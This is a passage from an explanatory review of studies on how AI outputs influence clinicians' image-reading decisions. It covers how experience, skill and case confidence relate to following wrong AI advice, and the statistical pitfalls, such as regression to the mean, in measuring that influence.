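| Group | Without AI | After heatmap | After verdict | Points lost | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
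| Students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | 9.6 | 16% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | 4.3 | 6% |
| All participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 4.8 | 8% |

Students were less accurate than the qualified radiographers at the start but lost more accuracy, so their larger loss cannot come from having had more correct answers to give up. At face value, the figures mean that students abandoned correct judgements more than twice as often as the radiographers did.

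These numbers are weak evidence, however. The loss for all participants is barely larger than the radiographers' loss, even though most participants were students. This seems to be because Rainey and colleagues averaged the percentages for each examination, so an examination that few people saw could count as much as one that many saw. Counting individual decisions instead gives a loss of about six points for students and four for radiographers. The final figures are based on only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Participants also gave their first answers about single images but their verdict on the whole examination, so some may have changed their answer because they had by then seen every view.

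The participants' own reports show a clearer difference. Students said that the AI's verdict, whether right or wrong, had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, significantly more often than radiographers (19.3%). When the AI was right, students gained 13.0 percentage points and radiographers 14.7. So radiographers reported changing their minds less often but gained at least as much from good advice. If that held in a larger sample, it would mean that they were better at choosing which advice to take, not just less willing to change their minds.

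Stubborn readers turn down good advice as well as bad. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) compared experts with novices and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

### What residents give up

All 20 readers in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, were radiology residents. They saw no images, so the study is generally a better guide to trainees' reasoning than to their skill at reading scans. They read invented case reports that described the findings, along with a percentage that they took to be the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. They then chose a BI-RADS category and a plan, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they chose the wrong plan.

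Ten of the twenty residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year, and all had completed a rotation in breast radiology. Each resident saw some cases with an estimate that fitted the findings and others with one that was badly wrong.

| Residents | Correct category, estimate right | Correct category, estimate wrong | Correct plan, estimate right | Correct plan, estimate wrong |
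|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 57.3% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5 | 88.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, but the early residents chose the correct plan far less often. The 19.4% figure combines both groups. Residents chose the correct category despite a wrong estimate in 93 cases, and in 18 of these they still chose a wrong plan. Advanced residents chose only eight wrong plans in total under wrong estimates, so at least ten of the 18 came from early residents. Early residents accounted for only 29 of the 93 cases, so they chose a wrong plan in at least a third of those 29, compared with at most one in eight for advanced residents.

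The cancer cases suggest that the early residents often took their plans straight from the estimate. When the estimate was correct, they chose the right plan for 92% of the cancers but the right category for only 44%. Those categories were probably too poor to have led to so many correct plans. When the estimate wrongly suggested a lower risk, the share of correct plans fell to 48%.

The paper concludes that trainees often judge the category independently but follow the AI when choosing a plan. Its totals support this less clearly than it suggests. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents chose the correct plan in 101 of 150 cases and the correct category in 93. If 18 of those 93 had a wrong plan, then 75 had both right, which leaves 26 cases with a correct plan and a wrong category, more than the 18 with a correct category and a wrong plan. Yet the paper reports a correct plan with a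 wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations, which does not fit its totals. Residents also did no readings without AI, so the study has no record of a resident choosing one plan and then changing it.

Early residents probably relied on the estimates for both categories and plans. It is less certain how well the advanced residents would resist wrong estimates when reading real mammograms. Someone who knows that a mass with irregular, spiky edges calls for a biopsy can reject a low risk estimate as soon as the report mentions such a mass. With a real image, the resident first has to notice the mass and judge its edges, and a wrong output could interfere with either step. The wrong estimates were also easy to spot, because they differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

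Nor can the simulation say whether the rotation or the extra years of training made the difference, because every advanced resident had both.

### Specialists who were still misled

Clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses from computers long before they had AI that reads images. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, can print a suggested diagnosis alongside the tracing. *Black Box Warning*, a paper about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

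Kücking and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Bond and others in which wrong automated diagnoses of these tracings significantly reduced the accuracy of both experts and non-experts, although the experts were less susceptible. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), which reports experiments with 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians, points out that AI is less transparent than older rule-based software and that its errors are less predictable. Newer systems may therefore make the expert's job harder, because knowing the task well does not tell a specialist where such a system is likely to fail.

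The largest of these comparisons between specialists and other doctors used chest X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Labeling the advice as AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

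Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other physicians were 37.5 points less accurate. By that measure, specialist training gave no protection. Radiologists did better on another measure from the same experiment. When given two cases with wrong advice, 27.5% of radiologists got both wrong, compared with 41.7% of the other physicians, and 28.3% of radiologists got both right, compared with 17.3% of the others.

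Those shares imply that radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong, and the other physicians about 38%. Adding back the drops of 40.1 and 37.5 points gives roughly 90% and 75% when the advice was correct. Wrong advice therefore reduced radiologists' correct answers by about 44% and the other physicians' by about 50%, so most of the accuracy gap between the groups was already there when the advice was correct.

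A difference in unaided accuracy, rather than deference, could fully explain even the specialists' small remaining advantage. Gaube and colleagues did not test anyone without advice, and good advice probably raised the non-specialists' scores more. If the radiologists would have been right 85% of the time alone and the other physicians 60%, the estimated flip rates would be 41% for the radiologists and 37% for the others, making the specialists slightly more deferential.

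The radiologists were better at noticing wrong advice. They rated its quality about one point lower than that of right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Yet when the advice was wrong, about half of the radiologists' diagnoses were still wrong.

Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was in a place readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. Specialists learn about these blind spots in training, but that helps only if they remember to check them. A radiologist who reads the wrong advice, checks only the obvious areas and finds nothing to contradict it has little advantage over a student.

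## When experience and skill do not predict the effect of AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how AI changed the accuracy of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI helped some radiologists and made others less accurate, but neither experience nor skill predicted which. Experience seemed to protect radiologists in other experiments, but those had far smaller samples.

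### What 140 radiologists gained and lost

The X-rays came from 324 patients at Stanford. For each patient, radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. The AI, CheXpert, which performs about as well as board-certified radiologists, gave probabilities on the same scale, without marks or explanations. Yu and colleagues treated the average answer of five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, as the truth. If a radiologist put a finding at 30 and the panel's average was 10, the error was 20 points.

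Of the 140 radiologists, 107 worked for companies that read scans remotely, and each read 30 patients' X-rays with AI and 30 other patients' without it. The remaining 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and read the same 60 patients' X-rays both ways, in sessions two weeks apart. In the AI readings, all of them saw the AI's probabilities alongside the X-ray, so they did not have to form their own view first. They had also read about the AI's performance and practised with it before they began.

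The effect of AI on a radiologist is their average error without it minus their average error with it, so a positive number means AI helped. Individual effects ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points. These numbers are small partly because most of the findings were absent from most of the X-rays and easy to rule out. Without AI, the middle half of the radiologists were within about two points of each other, so gaining or losing a point could noticeably change how a radiologist ranked among colleagues. The effects ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 points on the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal.

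Yu and colleagues had survey answers from 136 of the radiologists. They compared those who had up to six years' experience (the median) to those who had more. They also compared chest specialists to other radiologists, and people who had used AI tools before to people who had not. None of these comparisons showed a significant difference in the overall effect of AI. A model combining all three characteristics did not predict the effect any better. The radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.070 points, and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.091.

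The 95% confidence interval around each of those averages extends about 0.3 points either way, so the study rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Dividing the radiologists by how much AI actually helped them, as a perfect predictor would, gave one group that gained 0.472 points and another that lost 0.357. Even allowing generously for uncertainty, the three characteristics could account for only about half of that difference.

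Skill did predict who was most accurate with AI, because radiologists who made larger errors without it generally still made larger errors with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that junior clinicians did worse with AI than senior ones after adjusting for scan type. This comparison does not show how much AI changed either group's performance.

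### Luck that looks like an effect of AI

The weakest readers have the most errors for AI to correct, but regression to the mean explains much of the larger benefit they seem to get in a simple analysis of the chest X-ray data. An unusually good or bad result is often partly luck, and the next result tends to be closer to average because the luck rarely repeats.

Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10 points. In a short test without AI, one averages an error of 12 by bad luck and the other 8 by good luck. With AI, both average 10. The AI seems to have helped the first radiologist by two points and harmed the second by two, although it affected neither.

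The mistake is to use the same unaided readings twice, once to judge how skilled the readers are and again as the starting point for measuring what AI did to them. Bad luck then makes a reader look less skilled and also makes the AI look more helpful. If the AI has no effect on anyone, the benefit that it appears to bring for each extra point of unaided error is

variance due to luck / (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

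If half the variance (a measure of spread) in readers' measured unaided error is luck, a useless AI will seem to give readers an extra half-point of benefit for each additional point of that error. The difference between the two radiologists above is entirely luck, so the apparent benefit rises by a full point for each additional point of error.

Split sampling avoids this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. The radiologist who scored 12 by bad luck would still count as a weak reader, but their expected error without AI on the other cases would be 10, so the AI would no longer appear to help. To avoid wasting data, Yu and colleagues did this one patient at a time, using each patient to measure the effect of AI and judging the radiologist's skill from all the other patients that radiologist had read without AI. They also corrected for imprecise measurement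 of skill, which makes any real link between skill and the effect of AI look weaker.

In the analysis that used the same cases to measure both unaided error and the benefit of AI, each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.357 points of extra benefit, a highly significant result. With split sampling, which used separate cases for the two measurements, the link was no longer statistically significant. The change was especially large among the radiologists with the lowest unaided error. AI appeared to worsen their error by 1.15 points in the same-case analysis, but by only 0.25 points with split sampling, an amount that chance could easily explain.

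When researchers rank readers by their unaided scores and then subtract those same scores to find the effect of AI, the best readers will tend to look harmed even if AI had no effect on them, because luck contributed to some of their high scores. The experiments that group radiologists by years of experience avoid this problem, because luck in a test cannot change how long someone has practised. Kücking and colleagues also avoided it in their wound-care experiment by using one set of photographs to measure skill and another to measure the influence of AI.

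### A larger sample from the same experiment

Skill may still matter somewhat. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed data from 227 radiologists in the same research project. He, too, measured skill on different cases from those used as the no-AI baseline for the effect. He turned each probability into a yes-or-no answer and counted how often it agreed with the expert panel. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

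A radiologist who was one standard deviation more accurate than another gained 0.34 percentage points less from AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Martin compared radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the difference grew to 0.69 points and became significant. The average gain was about half a point, so a difference this large would leave a radiologist one standard deviation above average in accuracy with roughly no gain.

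Martin's findings do not overturn those of Yu and colleagues. When he restricted his analysis to 140 radiologists listed as the ones in their study, the estimate pointed the same way but was no longer significant. The two studies also measure different things. If the panel's average is 10, a radiologist who moves from 20 to 40 has a larger error, but the yes-or-no answer is still a correct no. Martin had not registered his analysis in advance, and the link with confidence was no longer significant under another common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy.

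Other research has found smaller gains among experienced readers. AuntMinnie describes an experiment led by Severin Schramm in Munich, in which 12 readers used a language model to suggest diagnoses from their descriptions of brain scans. The model gave more accurate answers when more experienced readers wrote the descriptions, yet those readers' own accuracy improved less. They may have had fewer mistakes to correct. The smaller average gain does not show whether they were better at rejecting the model's wrong answers.

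### The harm from large AI errors

The size of the AI's error predicted its effect much better than any information Yu and colleagues had about the radiologists. When the AI was within 20 points of the expert panel, radiologists' error fell by 0.679 points on average. When the AI was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.845 points.

The table shows how AI affected radiologists' error. Negative numbers mean that AI made them less accurate. The last two columns separate predictions that were too high (above the panel's estimate of a finding's likelihood) from those that were too low.

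| Size of AI error | All predictions | AI too high | AI too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | 0.679 | 0.398 | 2.483 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.509 | −2.933 | 2.698 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.556 | −5.018 | 2.089 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.569 | −6.968 | −3.560 |
| Over 80 | −16.845 | −16.845 | no cases |

Almost all the harm came from predictions that were too high. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was up to 60 points too low. If they tended to overestimate disease when reading alone, a low prediction could have pulled them closer to the panel's average. For example, if the panel's average was 40, a radiologist who would have answered 65 might settle on a more accurate 50 after seeing the AI's mistaken estimate of 10.

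This is the reverse of the British eye-tracking experiment, in which missing marks did harm and false ones did not. Neither kind of AI error is therefore always more harmful. The effect may depend on whether readers already tended to miss findings or to report false ones, and that could differ between a chest X-ray with 15 possible findings and a mammogram in a test set with many cancers.

The figure for the largest errors also comes from only 371 assessments, made with and without AI. Each patient's X-ray was read about 44 times across the study, so those assessments probably cover only eight or so combinations of a patient and a finding. The 95% confidence interval, from −24.3 to −9.4, leaves little doubt that AI did harm in those cases. But Yu and colleagues used the program's real mistakes rather than invented ones, and they warn that the results cannot explain how the harm arose. The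 X-rays on which the program made large errors may have had other features that made its advice unusually persuasive.

### What an average effect can hide

Yu and colleagues cite the 2023 mammography experiment among the earlier work that their findings challenge. In that experiment and others, less experienced radiologists followed wrong output more often. The findings may not conflict, because the earlier experiments looked at what readers did when AI was wrong, while Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicted the effect of AI averaged over all its predictions, most of which were good.

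Two readers can have the same average gain from AI even if its errors harm one much more than the other. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases. A novice gains 4 points of accuracy on those cases and loses 20 on the rest, while an expert gains 2 and loses 2. Both gain 1.6 points overall.

| Reader | Effect when AI is right | Effect when AI is wrong | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +4 | −20 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = +1.6 |
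| Expert | +2 | −2 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = +1.6 |

In this example, a study of average effects would find no difference between the novice and the expert, although wrong output does ten times as much harm to the novice. Something similar happened in the Munich experiment, where the residents gained most from the software's correct marks and were also the most affected by its false ones.

Yu and colleagues reported the effect of experience across all AI predictions and the effect of AI error across all radiologists, but not how experience changed the effect of wrong predictions. Their results therefore do not show whether the more experienced radiologists resisted wrong predictions better.

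Their published figures also show that the averages could easily hide a twofold difference in harm between less and more experienced radiologists. The 140 radiologists made 215,100 assessments, and the AI was within 20 points of the panel in 82% of them. The average effect of AI was only about 0.08 points, judging by the two groups that the combined model produced. Radiologists must have lost about 2.6 points on the other 18% for the gains on the 82% to shrink to that average. If the less experienced half had lost 3.5 points there and the more experienced half 1.75, their overall averages would differ by only about 0.3 points, which is about the same as the margin of error on each group's average.

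The largest errors barely affect the averages because they account for fewer than one in 500 assessments. Even if they did ten times as much harm to less experienced radiologists as to the others, the two groups' averages would differ by less than 0.05 points. But the difference could be serious for a patient whose X-ray was among those assessments.

Yu and colleagues' decision to split the radiologists at six years of experience may also have mattered, because it put someone with one year in the same group as someone with five. In Munich, the residents who followed the false marks had no more than a year of neuroradiology experience, and radiologists with two or three years were much less affected. If most of the protection comes from the first year or two of practice, comparing radiologists on either side of six years would largely miss it.

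Another possible explanation is that experience does little to protect radiologists from being misled. The AI gave a single number for each finding, with no mark that an expert could check and dismiss. In the source experiment, it did not improve performance on average, even though its predictions were good. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement. If senior radiologists make those mistakes as often as junior ones, years of practice will not help them much.

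### Were the best mammogram readers hurt most?

An older study raises the possibility that diagnostic software could harm skilled readers' decisions more than those of less skilled readers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) re-analysed an experiment on computer-aided detection, a forerunner of current AI that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In the experiment, 50 readers, most of them radiologists, interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the software, 60 of them from women with cancer. The original researchers had found no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught, and no sign that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

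Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader by taking the share of women with cancer they recalled and subtracting the share of healthy women they recalled. A perfect reader would score 1, and a reader who recalled women at random would score 0. The researchers classed a cancer as difficult if at least half the readers missed it without the software.

The software raised the 44 lower-scoring readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six highest-scoring readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). These opposite effects could have cancelled out in the original analysis.

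The software might plausibly hurt strong readers on difficult cancers because they had more correct judgements to abandon. It correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, and readers may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Without the software, the six best readers found 40% of these cancers and the others 29%. A fall of 14.5 points from 40% would correspond to the best readers abandoning about 36% of their correct judgements.

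Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers on the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones, so regression to the mean could have produced much of the result. Without the software, the 50 readers found about 31% of the difficult cancers on average. If the top six had found 40% only through luck, their sensitivity would be expected to fall to about 31% on a second reading, with or without the software. That would account for nearly ten of the 14.5 points by which their sensitivity fell when they used the software.

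A little luck could put a reader in the top group. Finding two more of the 60 cancers raises a reader's score by 0.03, and the group's cut-off, 0.65, was only 0.08 above the average. Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unlikely to have influenced their results much, because readers' scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, and with only 50 readers that is weak evidence that the two were unrelated.

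They also chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the software appeared to help and hurt. They describe the analysis as exploratory. The confidence intervals do not account for how the dividing lines were chosen, so they understate the true uncertainty.

In Povyakalo and colleagues' statistical model, the highest-scoring reader's largest loss was on cancers that the software had marked correctly, which is hard to reconcile with readers being misled by missing marks. The estimated chance that this reader would recall a moderately difficult cancer of this kind fell from 71% to 28%. A software error cannot explain that drop, although a lucky first reading might. When the researchers looked directly at the top six readers' results, they found no significant effect on either the correctly or the incorrectly marked cancers taken separately.

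Software that marks cancers on mammograms can do harm when its output is wrong. In two earlier studies by Povyakalo and colleagues, which included many cancers that the software failed to mark correctly, radiologists found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the best readers suffered most. Split sampling could test that claim with the same data, by ranking readers on half of the mammograms and measuring the effect of the software on the other half.

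### Testing each radiologist

Yu and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they studied predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI, so they suggest measuring each radiologist's response to it on representative cases before deciding whether to provide it. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, argues in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that AI assistance should be personalised because the average effect hides differences between radiologists.

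Such a test would have to include enough AI errors to show how the radiologist handles them. With the program in this study, someone reading 60 patients' X-rays would make 900 assessments but see only one or two errors of more than 80 points. A good average result could come entirely from the program's correct predictions. Adding more errors would make the test more informative but less like ordinary work.

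A single test could also go out of date. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the positive findings to accepting nearly all of them.

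Those rates do not show who was misled, because they do not separate correct rejections of false alarms from dangerous rejections of real clots. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check its findings less carefully. Either would raise the rate of agreement, and only a comparison with the correct diagnoses could show which had happened.

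## The reader's confidence in the case

A reader's training and experience stay the same throughout the day, but their confidence varies from case to case. Confidence could therefore explain why the same reader rejects one wrong AI output and follows another. In experiments with dermatologists and radiology residents, readers changed their answers more often when they had been unsure before seeing the AI output. This is partly reasonable, and a reader who never changes an answer is not necessarily using the AI well.

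### Why an unsure reader moves further

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 60% chance of cancer means odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears in patients with cancer divided by how often it appears in patients without it. If software labels 18% of cancers and 90% of harmless lesions "benign", that label has a likelihood ratio of 18/90, or 0.2, and cuts the odds of cancer to a fifth of what they were.

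Two readers examine the same lesion. The first puts the chance of cancer at 60% and the second at 95%. Both then see the AI's label.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer before the AI output | 60% | 95% |
| Odds before | 1.5 | 19 |
| Odds after (× 0.2) | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Chance of cancer after the AI output | 23% | 79% |

Both readers treat the label as equally strong evidence, but the first reader's confidence that the patient has cancer falls by 37 percentage points and the second's by 16. If each reader diagnoses whatever is more likely than not, only the first changes the diagnosis. That reader's plan might not change, since a 23% chance of cancer would normally still justify a biopsy.

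On average, the first reader is right to accept the software's benign label. If this reader's confidence is accurate, 60 out of 100 lesions given a 60% chance of being cancer should be cancers. The software labels about 11 of those cancers benign, along with 36 of the 40 harmless lesions, so accepting the label every time corrects 36 mistakes and creates about 11. Out of 100 lesions that the second reader gives a 95% chance of being cancer, the software labels about 17 cancers and four or five harmless lesions benign, so accepting the label would do far more harm than good.

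The first reader's 11 missed cancers are still commission errors. This reader's flip rate on such lesions is 100%, because every wrong "benign" label overturns a correct diagnosis. So a high flip rate in cases where readers are unsure does not necessarily mean they reasoned badly.

Weight of advice can also make an unsure reader look more deferential than a confident one when both treat the evidence identically. In a test set where half the lesions are cancers, a "benign" label from this software would correspond to a 17% chance of cancer. An unsure reader who then lowers their estimate of the chance of cancer from 60% to 23% has a weight of advice of 0.85, compared with 0.20 for a confident reader who moves from 95% to 79%.

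### When the AI finds the same cases hard

These calculations assume that the software's errors are independent of the reader's, so that it is as reliable on lesions the reader finds difficult as on any others. It will often be less reliable on the difficult ones. On a blurred image, for example, the same software might label 60% of cancers and 80% of harmless lesions benign. The likelihood ratio for a benign label would then be 0.75, so the first reader's confidence that the lesion is cancer should fall only from 60% to 53%, and the reader should keep the original diagnosis. A reader who relied on the software's usual performance would fall to 23% and change the diagnosis.

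In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the same images tended to mislead both the radiologists and the AI. Among patients who did not have a finding, according to the expert panel, radiologists working without the AI gave the finding a higher probability when the AI's prediction was also higher.

To study how radiologists combined the two opinions, Agarwal and colleagues used 68 of their 227 participants, who had read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI. They concentrated on two broad findings, clouding of the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the space between the lungs. Their model is Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

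log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds without AI)

A reader who follows Bayes' rule gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own opinion (d), and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for any overlap between the AI's information and their own. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. They moved toward the AI, but by much less than Bayes' rule implies. This made their assessments less accurate than they could have been, because the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

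With those weights, a radiologist would treat a likelihood ratio of 0.2 as though it were about 0.66. In the example of the two readers, the first reader's estimate of the chance of cancer would fall from 60% to 48%, and the second's from 95% to 90%. Under Bayes' rule, a "benign" label changes the diagnosis of anyone who put the chance of cancer between 50% and 83%. With the radiologists' weights, that range narrows to between 50% and about 62%. Underweighting the AI therefore reduces both the number of correct diagnoses a wrong label can overturn and the number of mistakes a right label can correct.

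In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. This mistake can push a reader in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to estimate its probability at 20%. The AI responds to the same shadow and displays 30%. Because that is three times the usual rate, it looks like further support for the finding. A radiologist who took it as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 49%. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow and has no reason to change the estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would still rise to about 30%.

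Something like this happened in the experiment. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists' estimates were higher with AI than without it, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also identified the readings in which ignoring the overlap should move a radiologist in the wrong direction. AI moved radiologists' estimates about four percentage points further from the expert panel's answer on those readings. It moved their estimates almost ten points closer on readings where ignoring the overlap should still move them in the right direction, and not too far.

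The researchers did not preregister this modelling, which assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture what they saw in the image. It fits the results better than two simpler explanations. If radiologists had merely under-used the AI, its advice would have helped at least slightly everywhere, but the advice was harmful when the AI was uncertain. A habit of only raising estimates, perhaps from fear of being sued for a missed finding, would not explain why radiologists lowered theirs when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

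The AI improved radiologists' answers when they had been unsure without it, and worsened them when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This suggests that confidence did not protect them, but regression to the mean could have produced some of the pattern, because the unaided readings used to sort the cases into confident and unsure also seem to have been the baseline for measuring the AI's effect.

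### Confidence before the AI output

In an early test of how confidence affects whether doctors change their answers, Dreiseitl and Binder (2005, *Do physicians value decision support?*) asked 52 dermatologists to rate 25 images of skin lesions and decide whether each lesion should be cut out. The dermatologists then saw a computer system's rating and recommendation and could revise their answers. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in 24% of cases, and significantly less often when they had been confident. More experienced dermatologists also changed their diagnosis slightly less often.

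The 24% is not a flip rate, because it includes changes made when the system was right.

A larger experiment separates the harmful changes from the helpful ones. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 24 skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

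| First answer | AI output | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 changed to a wrong answer (14.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 changed to the right answer (10.0%) |

The flip rate was therefore 14.4%, and the dermatologists accepted correct advice even less often when they needed it. Both rates depend on how Küper and colleagues scored the slider. They counted an answer as right only if it was 40 or below for a benign lesion or 61 or above for a malignant one, so some of the "wrong" first answers came from dermatologists who had stayed near the middle because they were undecided.

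Dermatologists who were generally more confident in their first answers gave the AI less weight and kept more of their correct answers when it was wrong. These correlations compare one dermatologist with another, so they don't show whether the same dermatologist was harder to mislead on a case where they felt sure.

Some of the result also follows from how confidence was measured. Küper and colleagues counted a first answer as confident if the slider was within 20 points of either end, rather than asking the dermatologists how sure they were. Two dermatologists might correctly judge a lesion to be malignant, one at 64 and the other at 95, before seeing a wrong AI output of 20. If both defer equally to the AI, giving it a weight of 0.1 (about the average in this experiment), the first moves to just under 60 and now counts as wrong. The second, whose confident answer started further from the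 cutoff, moves to 87.5 and still counts as right.

The best evidence on case confidence among readers with little experience comes from *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), a study from Craiova, Romania. Ten radiology residents who had spent three to 12 months in breast imaging read 112 mammography examinations, each covering one or two breasts, for 2,230 readings in total. For each breast, they gave a BI-RADS category and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their own first answers and the output of a commercial AI system, and could change either rating.

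Readers changed the category in 23.3% of readings where their initial confidence was 1, in 27.0% where it was 2, and in only 3.6% where it was 5. The changes generally followed the AI's output. When the software found nothing, 67 of the 79 changes were to a less suspicious category, and when it reported high suspicion, 63 of the 66 changes were to a more suspicious one.

Residents might have changed their answers in many of the doubtful cases on a second look even without AI, and Cîrlig and colleagues had no control group to test this. Showing residents their first answers probably reduced random changes, but it would not have stopped them from reconsidering cases they had found hard.

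Of the 216 changes in category, 131 moved closer to the category that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved further away. Unsure residents were therefore more open to an influence that helped more often than it harmed. The published results do not break down the good and bad changes by residents' initial confidence, so they can't show whether unsure residents were also worse at telling good advice from bad.

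The mammography experiment in Cologne fits the same pattern: the inexperienced readers who followed wrong suggestions most also rated their own answers least reliable. This makes it hard to separate the effects of confidence and experience. A beginner may accept a wrong suggestion because they know little about mammograms, or because they correctly doubt their own knowledge.

### Confidence after the AI output

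The Craiova residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with the experts' category went from 46.6% to 47.6%, an increase that chance could explain. The added confidence was partly justified, because among the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, the share that residents also rated that suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no rise in false alarms.

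In 325 readings, the residents kept their category and changed only their confidence. They had to choose a reason from three options, and for 83.4% of these readings they chose trust in the AI over their initial judgement. They chose a finding that the AI had pointed out for only 5.5%, so something new in the image rarely made them more or less sure. Trusting the AI over one's own judgement is an odd way to describe keeping one's own answer, so many residents may simply have meant that the AI agreed with them.

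Agreement is evidence when the AI's errors are independent of the reader's. The software in the first example labels 82% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions "cancer", a likelihood ratio of 8.2. A reader who is 60% sure of cancer before seeing that label should be 92% sure afterwards. On the blurred images, the software labels 40% of cancers and 20% of harmless lesions "cancer", so the ratio is only 2 and the same reader should be 75% sure. A reader who overlooks this difference will end up much too sure, especially on difficult images, where both opinions are least reliable.

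More experienced readers can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich by Lemke and colleagues. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI systems, with at least 14 days between sessions. Four of the five reported greater confidence with AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, and in several pairings of radiologist and software it fell for lung nodules and for fluid around the lungs because of extra false positives.

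In some pairings, the radiologists also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often. This saves time when their added confidence is justified, but when it isn't, it removes a second chance to catch the error.

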